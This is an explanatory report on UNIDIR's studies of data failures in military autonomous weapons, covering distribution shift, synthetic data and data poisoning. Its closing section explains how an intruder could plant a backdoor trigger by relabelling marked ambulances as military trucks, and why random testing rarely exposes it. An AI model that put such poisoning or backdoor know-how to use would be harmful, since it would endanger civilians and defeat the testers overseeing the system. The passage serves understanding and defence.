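# UNIDIR's research on data failures, poisoning and spoofing in military autonomy

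## UNIDIR and its studies of military autonomy

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies weapons and security and advises governments on both. It is based in Geneva, where many of the world's disarmament talks take place. Since 2013 its researchers have written about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. They have also written about other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work concerns data. An autonomous weapon acts on data from its sensors and, often, on patterns that its designers drew from earlier data. It can fail when either kind of data is missing or wrong, when an enemy has falsified it, or when the battlefield is unlike anything the designers prepared for.

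### An adviser without legal powers

UNIDIR opened in 1980 within the UN Institute for Training and Research, and the General Assembly made it autonomous two years later, according to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), a resolution adopted by 141 votes to one, gave the institute its statute. The institute's director reports to the Assembly every year, and the Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament also serves as its board of trustees.

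Almost all of UNIDIR's research money comes from voluntary contributions. Its *Funding and support* puts donor income for 2025 at 12 million US dollars, from 44 donors, and describes the share from the UN's regular budget as modest. The donors that year included all five permanent members of the Security Council, among them Russia and the United States, which are both developing AI weapons. In its 2024 report to the General Assembly, the institute listed the yearly fall in unearmarked funding among the risks to its own autonomy, since a donor who earmarks a grant has a say in what the institute studies. In 2021, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft funded the programme that covers military AI.

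Much of UNIDIR's work on autonomous weapons is meant for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) goes through the group's agenda and summarizes what the institute's 15 studies to that date had found on each topic. On definitions, for example, delegates disagreed about what makes a weapon "fully" autonomous. UNIDIR's researchers had found that states could draw the line by the weapon's technical features, by the role left to a human, by the tasks the machine performs alone, or by some combination of the three. They left the choice to states.

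The GGE has moved slowly. Under a 2023 mandate it has been working on elements of a possible instrument, and from 2024 its Dutch chair took successive versions of a "rolling text" through the group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Convention's 128 member states agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" an accord by 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate to begin drafting, as quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the legally binding rules that about 100 countries wanted. Because the Convention works by consensus, it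 is unclear whether the accord will be binding.

UNIDIR's influence in these talks comes from its access and usefulness, since it cannot oblige a state to do anything. It briefs all the UN's regional groups every quarter. Its first global conference on AI, security and ethics, in 2025, drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). A small delegation with no engineers can use a definition or a worked example from a UNIDIR study in negotiations. In 2024, the General Assembly spoke of the institute's "significant contribution" to thinking on disarmament, a phrase that UNIDIR (2025) repeated in its next annual report.

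A UNIDIR study is not a UN position. A notice at the front of the studies states that the named authors are solely responsible for the views expressed, which do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations, UNIDIR or its sponsors. A government can therefore treat a finding it dislikes as one researcher's opinion, and a government that quotes a finding in support of its own position cannot claim that other states have accepted it.

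### The studies, by date

These are the publications that bear most directly on data failures and on what states might do about them:

- 2016: *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, on accidents.
- 2017: a study of autonomous weapons and cyber operations.
- 2018: *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, on bias from training, coding, design or deployment.
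- 2019: a primer on data for readers without technical training.
- 2020: *The Black Box, Unlocked*, on predictability and understandability.
- 2021: *Known Unknowns*, on data issues, the institute's term for faults and mismatches in a system's data.
- 2023: a study of the risks of AI, and another on synthetic data, which a computer generates in place of real records.
- 2025: an evidence-based road map for policy on military AI.
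- 2026: a framework of responsible behaviour for industry, guidelines for national strategies, and a report on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

The earlier titles are mostly about how weapons go wrong, and the later ones are increasingly about what governments and companies should do. UNIDIR has also widened its subject from weapons to military AI in general. In June 2026, UNIDIR (2026) presented a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which it calls a permanent platform for governing AI in that field.

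### How the institute gathers its evidence

UNIDIR's researchers read the literature, consult specialists and hold exercises, but run few technical experiments of their own. The primer *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) is a fair example of the first two methods. Kostopoulos, an outside consultant, thanks four specialists for their comments and supports the text with 32 footnotes. Some cite academic papers, but many cite trade magazines, consultancies and news sites. The primer's best-known technical result, about a vision system that failed to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, comes from academic research on self-driving cars.

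Evidence of this kind, borrowed from civilian systems, can be sound. But it shows how those systems behaved under conditions that somebody else chose, and the UNIDIR author has to infer from it how a weapon would behave in a war. Armed forces seldom publish test results for their own systems, so the institute has little else to work from. Its technical claims are strongest on whether a type of failure can happen, and much weaker on how often it happens in military use.

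The third method is more the institute's own. In a table-top exercise, people talk their way through an invented scenario and say what they would decide at each step, without any equipment in the room. Between 2020 and 2021 UNIDIR held a series of these on human control of autonomous weapons, with 198 experts from 75 countries. According to Spazian and colleagues, the exercises identified what should inform the type and level of human control over a weapon:

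- the weapon's technical characteristics;
- the doctrine, rules of engagement and restrictions that its users have worked out during testing and review;
- the operation, with its surroundings, target and adversary;
- the military gain or loss from using autonomy there;
- the law.

An exercise like this shows how officers, lawyers and diplomats from very different countries reason and where they disagree, but it doesn't test machines. The views of nearly two hundred experts are a reasonable guide to what the law allows and what commanders want, but a poor guide to what engineers will achieve within five years. Spazian and colleagues' broadest conclusion from the series was that a system performing every step of a mission autonomously was, in all likelihood, not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. More limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions,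 could be feasible and lawful. The legal judgement may well stand, but the technical one has held up poorly. By November 2026, ABC News reports, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in some conflict zones.

### Models, sensors and the rest of the weapon

A few machine learning terms recur in all of these studies, and a hypothetical drone can illustrate them. Suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone that identifies military trucks in its own video. The engineers start with training data, here several thousand earlier images, each with a label such as "truck", "tractor" or "ambulance". A learning program predicts the label of each image, compares the prediction with the recorded label, and slightly adjusts a large set of internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer. After many rounds, the numbers settle. The model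 consists of these numbers and the formula that uses them.

In flight, the model receives sensor input, in this case new camera frames, and usually outputs a score for each label, such as 0.91 for truck, 0.06 for tractor and 0.03 for ambulance. A human-written rule then turns the scores into an action, such as drawing a box on the operator's screen whenever the score for "truck" passes 0.9.

Training reduces the model's errors on the images in the training data, but it does not directly ensure accuracy on images unlike them. A simple model of this kind also has to divide its score among the labels it has. If the drone passes over a school bus and the model has no label for buses, it will still return scores for truck, tractor and ambulance, and one of them may be high.

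Kostopoulos points out that autonomous functions can work without machine learning. A gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed needs only a rule and a radar, but it still depends on sensor input, so bad data can make it fail. Kostopoulos's claim that machine learning always requires big data fairly describes the image recognition that military users mostly have in mind, but many methods learn from small data sets.

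The model is also only one part of the machine. Spazian and colleagues urge diplomats to treat an autonomous weapon as a "system of systems", in which the software works with sensors, moving parts and control interfaces, among other parts. The imaginary drone has a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link, a flight controller and a screen in front of an operator. If the model correctly finds a truck but the navigation receiver is 300 metres out, the drone reports a real truck in the wrong place. Testing the model alone would not reveal the fault. Parts can also affect one another in ways nobody planned, and Spazian and colleagues consider such hidden interactions more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

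### The data chain

Kostopoulos divides the life of data into four stages: creation, collection, organization and use. Both people and machines can act at every stage, and the drone passes through all four.

Data creation happens when a sensor or a person records something. At night, the drone's thermal camera turns infrared radiation from a warm engine into pixels, and its radio receiver logs the signal from a nearby handset. The primer sorts detection methods by what they pick up, such as radio waves, sound, heat, light or vibration. It also separates active sensors, which send out a wave and read the reflection, from passive ones, which only receive. A thermal camera is passive, so it does not give the drone away, but it detects little once the engine has cooled. A soldier who photographs a captured truck for the training set also creates data.

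The drone records far more footage than anyone keeps. An analyst may go through it and save useful clips, or a program on board may store only the frames in which it detects a vehicle. The choice of route also affects what is collected. If every flight followed main roads, the archive will contain trucks on tarmac but hardly any under trees, and nothing in it will indicate the gap. An adversary can also interfere during collection by showing the collector something misleading.

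Organization covers labelling, sorting and deciding which data deserve weight. Kostopoulos gives it the closest attention because this is where human biases enter most easily, and the primer describes four of them. Anchoring lets the first information a person meets influence how they judge later information, so a data scientist who started out in electronic warfare may give that kind of data too much weight. Under confirmation bias, an analyst who has learned that certain air manoeuvres are a form of deception may label every such manoeuvre as deception, even when it is innocent. The availability heuristic favours whatever comes to mind quickly, such as last week's briefing. The bandwagon effect favours what other people already believe, which for social media data can mean trusting whatever has spread furthest. For the drone, confirmation bias is probably the most dangerous. If the people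 who label the images believe that any truck near the front is military, they will label a farmer's truck as military, and the model will repeat the error faster than any analyst could.

In the last stage, a person or a machine acts on the data. Kostopoulos judged in 2019 that people had their largest role here, since they decide what the data are for and set the limits. It was already possible to hand more of these decisions to machines, and the primer lists this among the main points of discussion in the GGE. The drone's output, a score of 0.91, can go to an analyst, who reviews the picture, or straight to an armed drone. The data and the model are the same in both cases, but in the second, a labelling error made months earlier can kill someone before anyone has checked the output.

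The primer calls for data integrity at every stage, meaning that the data are accurate, complete, consistent and safe from outside manipulation. It adds that integrity has little use without context. For example, a perfectly accurate image of a truck is not enough to determine whether the truck is a lawful target.

The chain works well for teaching, but it is simpler than the practice. It has no separate stage for testing, where an army would hope to catch most of these errors. It also looks like a single line, although the drone's data go through it at least twice. The first pass takes months and produces a trained model. The second, from the camera to the score, takes a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for anyone to check a label or ask where an image came from. If the army then saves the new footage with the model's own labels and trains the next version on it, the model's mistakes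 become training data.

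## Incomplete, poor and mismatched data

Some data faults date from training, and others arrive during use in new input such as camera frames. In *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR's main study of the subject, Holland Michel (2021) writes that to work, a system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its designers used to build and test it. Such data are hard to get in war. Spazian and colleagues, summarizing the study for the GGE, list the most common data issues as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment data. They consider every autonomous system vulnerable to these issues.

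UNIDIR's list of data problems varies between publications. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, adds unlabelled data and bias to the 2021 list, and in 2025 UNIDIR wrote more loosely of the quality, availability and inherent biases of data. The 2021 list is the most useful for a weapon in the field because it concentrates on what the sensors collect during a mission. Deng also distinguishes harsh conditions, such as dust, smoke and worn sensors, from hostile acts, such as jamming. Hostile acts are aimed at a system's weak points, but they can have the same effect on the machine as harsh conditions.

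### The four data issues

Data are incomplete when something that matters to the task never reaches the system. Suppose that trees hide two trucks from a reconnaissance drone, or that its radio link drops a third of the frames. The model finds no trucks in the images it receives, so the operator's map shows an empty road. Unless the designers added a way to mark ground missing from the images, the operator cannot tell whether the road is empty or was not fully seen, and a commander who receives only the map has even less information.

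A crash in San Francisco in late 2023 shows the same fault outside the military. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) describes how a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors. Although its accelerometers had registered the collision, the car then moved off towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre, attributes this to software with no memory of a person who has left the camera's view.

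Low-quality data reach the model, but they are noisy, blurred or coarse. When vibration blurs the drone's picture, the model still returns scores, as it would for a sharp image. The score for "truck" may fall below 0.9, so the operator sees no box, or rise above 0.9 when the object is a hay wagon. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* cites Holland Michel as saying that a speck of dust on a sensor could, in a particular light, lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military. Any box on the screen looks equally crisp whether the picture is sharp or blurred. An analyst who opens the original picture may notice the problem, but a soldier who only hears a grid reference over the radio cannot.

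Incorrect data are readable but wrong, such as a navigation receiver's position reading that is off by 300 metres. Systems that use the data can then work as designed and still cause a disaster. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* discusses a strike on a school that a preliminary military investigation traced to outdated targeting data. A US Defense Intelligence Agency database had listed the school as a military facility, and the entry had been wrong for at least a decade. Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike. Some questioned how much weight AI systems should have in such decisions, and others blamed the procedures for verifying intelligence. However, a program and a human planner would both have received the same wrong entry, and a second analyst who checked the target against that database would not have found the error. An enemy can also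 supply false data on purpose, by spoofing.

The last data issue is a mismatch between development and deployment, which can occur even when the data is complete, sharp and accurate. Suppose the drone's engineers collected their images in summer and the army flies it in January. The camera takes a clear picture of a truck under a snow-covered tarpaulin, and the model gives "tractor" a score of 0.93. No warning light comes on because no component has broken. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting algorithm in an unfamiliar environment will produce confident but wrong outputs, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably catch them in real time.

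As an example of how such errors reach people, Holland Michel describes a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on the rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, Holland Michel told Popular Science for *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, and they might have no time to check it in a fast-moving fight. Each handover also discards some of the evidence that could have exposed the fault, as a picture becomes a label with a score, then a symbol on a map, then an order.

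The four categories overlap. A single cloud of smoke can hide one truck completely, blur another, and make the whole scene unlike anything in the training set, so it can count as incomplete data, low-quality data and a mismatch. The scheme sorts failures by symptom, which suits diplomats but is less helpful to engineers, because the repair depends on the cause. Cleaning the lens fixes a blur caused by dirt, for example, while an unfamiliar landscape requires new training images. Quality also depends partly on the training data, since blur does less harm to a model trained on blurred images. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, accordingly suggest that training images should include the defects that the camera will produce in the field and exclude those it will not. Mismatch is therefore the most general of the four issues, and the one with a developed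 mathematical theory.

### Distribution shift

Researchers in machine learning call this mismatch distribution shift. Let x stand for an input, such as a camera frame, and y for its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of an image with a label. The data in the field come from P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that

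P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

Training and ordinary testing both use data from P_train, so neither guarantees a low error under P_use unless the two distributions are close.

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, and P(x | y) the probability of an image given the label. Researchers name the main types of shift after the factor that changes.

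Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. This can happen when an army moves a drone from desert to forest, or flies it higher. A truck should still be labelled a truck, but the drone now takes pictures of a kind that was rare in training. Deng describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which an image classifier did badly on pictures taken from directly above a person, building or tank, and improved as the camera moved away and the viewing angle dropped. The researchers thought the classifier had probably been trained on photographs taken from the ground, which is a serious gap for a system meant to fly.

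Under label shift, the proportion of each class, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose that half of the vehicles in the training and test images were military, and that the model flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In the test, one flag in 20 is wrong. The army then sends a drone with this model over a town where 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are military. The model flags 95 of them, along with 495 civilian vehicles, so about five flags in six are wrong. Its accuracy is 95% in both places, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

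Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, so that the same image now has a different correct label. For example, an enemy that used to move ammunition in army trucks may start using farmers' pickups, so a pickup that would have been labelled civilian may now be a military vehicle. Similarly, if soldiers capture enemy tanks and bring them back to their own side, a tank with that silhouette could now be friendly as well as hostile. More training on the old images makes the problem worse because their labels are out of date.

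What an army can do about a shift depends on its type. Engineers can often detect covariate shift without labels by comparing new images with the training set. If they know the model's error rates for each class, they can estimate a label shift and correct the scores for it. Concept drift can't be detected from the images alone. Someone has to find out what the vehicles really were, which may not be possible after a strike. Research on remedies has often blurred these distinctions. The 2026 paper *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors* criticizes methods for adapting detectors to new places for treating the shift as a single phenomenon instead of separating its causes.

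### How a good test score can mislead

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how covariate shift can hide behind a good test result. Suppose that a model classifies 98% of images correctly in clear air and 70% in smoke. The testers use a set in which 95% of the images are clear and 5% are smoky. The overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

On the battlefield, half of the images are smoky:

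0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 70% = 84%.

The overall error rate has risen from 3.4% to 16%, nearly five times as high, even though the model and its performance in each condition are unchanged. With separate error rates for clear air and smoke, a commander could have predicted the higher rate from a weather report and a guess about the fighting.

Even separate figures can be imprecise. In a test set of 1,000 images, only 50 would show smoke, so the 95% margin of error on the smoke figure would be about 13 percentage points either way. The true accuracy in smoke could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, which would put the battlefield figure between about 78% and 90%. The example also assumes that the testers included smoke. If they had left it out, they would have reported 98% and had no way to predict the smoke or battlefield figures.

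### Measured losses

Since armies publish so few results, the best measurements come from open research on drones and aerial images. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) isolated the effect of fog in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They took videos of drones, filmed from the ground in clear weather, and added artificial fog at ten levels of thickness. The scenes, drones and correct answers stayed the same, so any loss in performance had to come from the fog. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the drones, avoids false alarms and draws its boxes tightly.

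A drone detector trained only on clear footage scored 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. In one frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest fog levels and missed it at the other eight. A trial with only one "clear" and one "foggy" setting could easily miss the narrow range in which the detector stops working. Levy Birkental and colleagues then trained a second detector on both clear and foggy images. It scored up to 0.320 higher in fog, on a scale of 0 to 1, but was 9.1% less accurate in clear air and still failed in the thickest fog.

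The 96% figure may overstate the effect of real fog. The formula makes the fog thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were because the camera's operators had been tracking them.

Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied detection with thermal cameras, which many armies rely on when ordinary cameras fail. They trained seven versions of a popular family of detectors on three public collections of thermal images and tested them on video sequences held out of training. One collection shows the same scenes recorded by two different cameras at once, so the researchers could compare the cameras without differences in scenery affecting the results. The choice of training data affected performance more than the model's generation or size did. A detector trained on one collection could perform well on another, while a detector trained on the second performed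 badly on the first.

The best detector tested still missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were more frequent with very small drones, against cluttered city backgrounds, and at thermal crossover, when a target and its background are at nearly the same temperature. The detectors examined each frame separately, so a surveillance system that follows a drone over several seconds would have more chances to find it. The 40% is an overall miss rate, not a drop from a better figure, so distribution shift does not account for all of it.

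Lenhard and colleagues found some obstacles in the public collections that are easy to overlook. Most of the cameras adjust their contrast to each scene, so the same engine can look brighter or darker from one frame to the next. Several collections have timestamps or aiming marks burned into the picture, and a model can learn to rely on these instead of the drone. The boxes marking the drones are also inconsistent across collections, because some annotators drew them around the body only and others included the arms and the blurred propellers.

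Changes in altitude and location also lower performance, though the published figures are harder to interpret. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that one leading detector scored 50% lower on a set of aerial images than on standard ground-level sets, and that another scored 30% lower on a different aerial set. The survey attributes these drops to the altitude and the cameras. But people are harder to detect from high up even for a model trained on such views, so the figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the difficulty of the task.

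Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, studied detectors trained to find vehicles in one region and then used in another. Training on artificial images of the new region raised a standard accuracy score by 4% to 23% over detectors trained only on the old region. The gain suggests a rough minimum for how much accuracy the detectors had lost by changing regions.

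The finding about training data suggests that an army would gain little by using much larger models than these small, civilian ones, at least for detectors of this family, because a larger model trained on the same images did little better. Getting the right images is harder than getting a larger model. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) finds that existing drone datasets often don't cover the weather and seasons in which a detector would be used.

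### Are such failures inevitable and unforeseeable?

Holland Michel calls the failures that follow from data issues "known unknowns", because they are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. At the study's launch, he said that all complex weapon systems fail, but that autonomous ones are unique in that their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" (UNIDIR, 2021).

"Inevitable" is accurate for a fleet over time. If a drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a data failure on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n flights is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 63% over 1,000 flights and more than 99% over 5,000. But the same formula applies to anything that can fail, including rifles, and failure on any particular flight is still unlikely. Calling failure inevitable omits how often the system fails and how badly, which a commander needs to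 know.

The more distinctive part of the claim is "wide". An armourer can learn all the ways a rifle jams, but a vision model can fail on far too many images for anyone to list. This probably doesn't make autonomous systems unique, since large conventional software also fails in ways its programmers never imagined, but it does make them unusually hard to test exhaustively.

Many failures that would surprise a soldier are not unforeseeable, because a tester with more time and money could have found them. Popular Science gives two examples of errors. If testing has shown that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that in battle. If the infrared sensor picks up several radiators close together and the system interprets the heat as people, and this never came up in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. But anyone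 who can think of the second error can also test for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), on testing for defence, says that the data needed for testing can exceed what is feasible to collect, and that testers may be unable to cover even the foreseeable uses and conditions.

Some errors are obvious. Popular Science reports that in an October 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company showed off an algorithm that could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

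Driverless cars offer the best evidence on how much designers fail to foresee, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Cummings sorted the causes of self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four categories:

| Category | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and another driver runs into it | 50% |
| Unexpected action by somebody else | 33% |
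| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, and 83% of the crashes fell into categories that became apparent after the cars were on the road. Low sun and shadows may explain some of the false detections, but nobody knows the cause for certain, and Cummings knows of no solution.

The figures are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often the cars crash or whether they crash more than human drivers do. A car that brakes hard and gets hit from behind may have had a good reason to brake, which is why Cummings writes of "possible" false detections. Still, the 50% is well above the rate of about 30% for rear-end collisions in human crashes. Cummings also notes that researchers have long known that such cars can detect obstacles that do not exist, so the surprise must have been largely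 in how many of the crashes this caused.

The evidence supports a narrower version of Holland Michel's claim. People can often foresee the type of failure, though sometimes only after a delay, but not what scene will trigger it or when. This affects who is responsible for the harm, since a commander who knows the type of failure has at least been warned. Such surprises are probably more frequent in war than on roads. Pedestrians have no reason to fool a car, as Law in Action observes, while soldiers work hard to blend into foliage. A car company also collects data on the same streets every day, whereas an army may get its first realistic data on the first day of fighting.

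### Synthetic data

Synthetic data, which usually share the statistical properties of an original dataset, offer one way to prepare for conditions that the real data lack. Deng's primer introduces diplomats to the subject. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes military image sets as often small and sensitive, because they show rare events and restricted equipment. Even where data exist, armed forces may not be able to use them. In a survey of US defence staff that Deng cites, only 13% of active-duty personnel said that their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

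Deng describes three broad ways of generating synthetic data. In a rules-based method, people specify the structure the data must follow, and a program generates data to fit it. This is cheap and works well for orderly records such as network traffic, but thousands of interlocking rules become unmanageable, and the rules reflect the biases of the people who write them. In a civilian example Deng cites, a model trained on synthetic air-quality readings gave better results than one trained on the originals, possibly because the synthetic set filled in readings that a broken sensor had failed to record.

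An agent-based model simulates how people, vehicles or devices respond to one another and records the results, which can include situations nobody scripted. Deng's example is a rescue drone that has to recognise people standing on their roofs in a flood, a scene so rare that few real photographs of it exist.

Deep-learning methods learn the patterns of existing data and produce new examples. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They train each other until the second can no longer tell the difference. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a few key features and learns to rebuild it from them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images, and can then turn noise into a new image.

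For the reconnaissance drone, the engineers could render correctly labelled images of one truck from every angle, in different light, snow and smoke. This directly remedies covariate shift, but only for conditions they have thought of. They could also produce more examples of a rare vehicle to teach the model to recognise it. Deng approves of such deliberate imbalance in some uses, such as spotting rare kinds of malicious network traffic, but warns of unintended consequences. One is label shift. A model trained on equal numbers of ambulances and rocket launchers will raise too many alarms in a town where ambulances are far more common, unless somebody corrects its scores. Synthetic data do not help with concept drift until people have noticed the change and updated the generator to reflect it.

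Synthetic data introduce a new mismatch that Deng calls the "reality gap", meaning subtle differences between the simulation and the world. Sophisticated models often exploit these differences. If every simulated truck casts a slightly too perfect shadow, the model may come to depend on the shadow and miss a real truck on an overcast day. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the gap as a form of distribution shift and traces it to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background and scene composition. Deng adds that too much synthetic data can "overfit" a system, so that it does well on its training data and poorly on anything else.

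The value of synthetic images depends largely on whether they supplement real images or replace them. *Class-specific diffusion models* cites clear gains from earlier work in which synthetic images supplemented real ones. *Beyond Clear Skies* reports that a synthetic collection improved drone detection, especially when combined with a small amount of real data. Results are worse when synthetic images replace real ones. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained some classifiers on images from the generator Stable Diffusion and others on real photographs selected from the generator's own training data. The classifiers trained on real photographs did consistently better. This makes sense because a generator can only recombine what it has learned, and it adds mistakes of its own. An army that has no pictures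 of an enemy's new vehicle cannot expect a generator to depict it accurately.

Simulation can also be used for testing. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) uses simulated aerial images to measure how well detectors perform in different weather, which is a cheap way to find weaknesses. A good result is less informative, because the simulator may leave out the conditions that cause failures. In the fog study, for example, the detector trained on fog was tested on fog generated by the same formula, so its gain of 0.320 may shrink in real fog. Cummings therefore wants governments to pay for physical test ranges, despite the expense, and warns that those who test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover the weapons' latent failures.

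## Data poisoning

The data faults described so far can all happen by accident, but an enemy can also cause them deliberately by tampering with the data a model learns from. In UNIDIR's 2019 primer, Kostopoulos defines data poisoning as omitting, replacing or adding data in order to corrupt or alter a learning model or algorithm.

The primer names collection, training and classification as three points of attack. During collection, an adversary deceives the person or machine that gathers the data. For instance, if enemy soldiers know which road a reconnaissance drone photographs, they can park dummy trucks there, and the army operating the drone may save the pictures and label them as real trucks. During training, an intruder breaks into the stored data and deletes, changes or adds records. Kostopoulos expects attackers to target defence contractors and military research organizations as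 well as the armed forces.

The intruder changes the labels during classification. In the primer's example, someone alters an image classifier's data so that it recognises ambulances and hospitals as valid military targets. The pictures stay genuine, so this attack would be hard to spot without checking each picture against its label.

### Where the definition is too wide

Under collection, the primer also lists the stop sign with stickers that a vision system failed to recognise. The stickers changed what the camera saw but left the training data and the model's parameters unchanged. Specialists in machine-learning security call this evasion, which means altering an input so that an untampered model misreads it. The example also does not fit the primer's own definition, which requires an intention to corrupt or alter the model. The confusion probably arises because the definition covers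 all data, not only training data.

Another of the primer's examples is doubtful for a similar reason. Kostopoulos suggests that a cyberattack could alter the heat threshold at which a weapon fires. If people set that threshold by hand, changing it sabotages a rule in working software and involves no machine learning.

The standard reference for these terms is now a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. Poisoning happens at the training stage and evasion after deployment. Conventional hacking falls outside the taxonomy. Applied to the primer's examples, it gives these results:

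| Example in the primer | What the attacker changes | Class under the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a collector of training data | Training examples | Data poisoning |
| Stickers on a stop sign | An input during use | Evasion |
| Breaking into stored training data | Training examples | Data poisoning |
| Relabelling ambulances as targets | Training labels | Data poisoning |
| Changing a hand-set heat threshold | A rule in working software | Conventional cyberattack |

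The distinction matters because the two attacks need different defences. If an army knows the origin of every training image and can prove that nobody has altered one since, it is well protected against an intruder who changes labels. Those measures do not protect it against stickers, which an enemy can design years after training has ended. Scott-Hayward (2022), in *Securing AI-based Security Systems*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also separates the two attacks and recommends adversarial training against evasion. Engineers add altered images with correct labels to the training set so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. This would not detect mislabelled images, such as an ambulance labelled as a target. A government that tells other states it has "protected its systems against data poisoning" could therefore mean different things, depending on whose definition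 it uses.

Evasion can become poisoning in a system that keeps learning. Disguising a truck so that a drone misidentifies it is evasion, but if the wrong label then ends up in the next model's training data, the disguise has also poisoned that data.

### Lower accuracy and hidden backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, until it is no longer worth using. Targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark painted on a vehicle. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later show the trigger to the working system.

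A backdoor can require much less poisoned data than a general loss of accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an archive contains 10,000 images of ambulances, and an intruder relabels 300 of them as military trucks. If the 300 are chosen at random, only 3% of the images that look like ambulances are labelled "truck", so a well-trained model will give an ambulance a "truck" score of about 0.03, far below the 0.9 needed to draw a box on the operator's screen. To make "truck" the likelier label, the intruder would have to relabel more than half of the ambulances.

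Now suppose that the 300 ambulances all carry the same unusual mark, which appears nowhere else in the archive. Every marked vehicle in the training data is therefore labelled "truck". The model can learn that the mark means "truck" and still label ordinary ambulances correctly. In the notation used for distribution shift, the intruder has barely changed P_train(y | x) for ordinary images but fully determines it for marked ones. A real model may instead ignore the mark, or start to mislabel unmarked ambulances as well.

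Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one input per million, the chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

The testers would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of including the mark that triggers the backdoor. Even then they might not notice the backdoor, because a model that is 96.6% accurate makes about 340 errors in 10,000 tests, and the backdoor would add one more. If the enemy has chosen a mark that never occurs in ordinary life, random tests will never include it.

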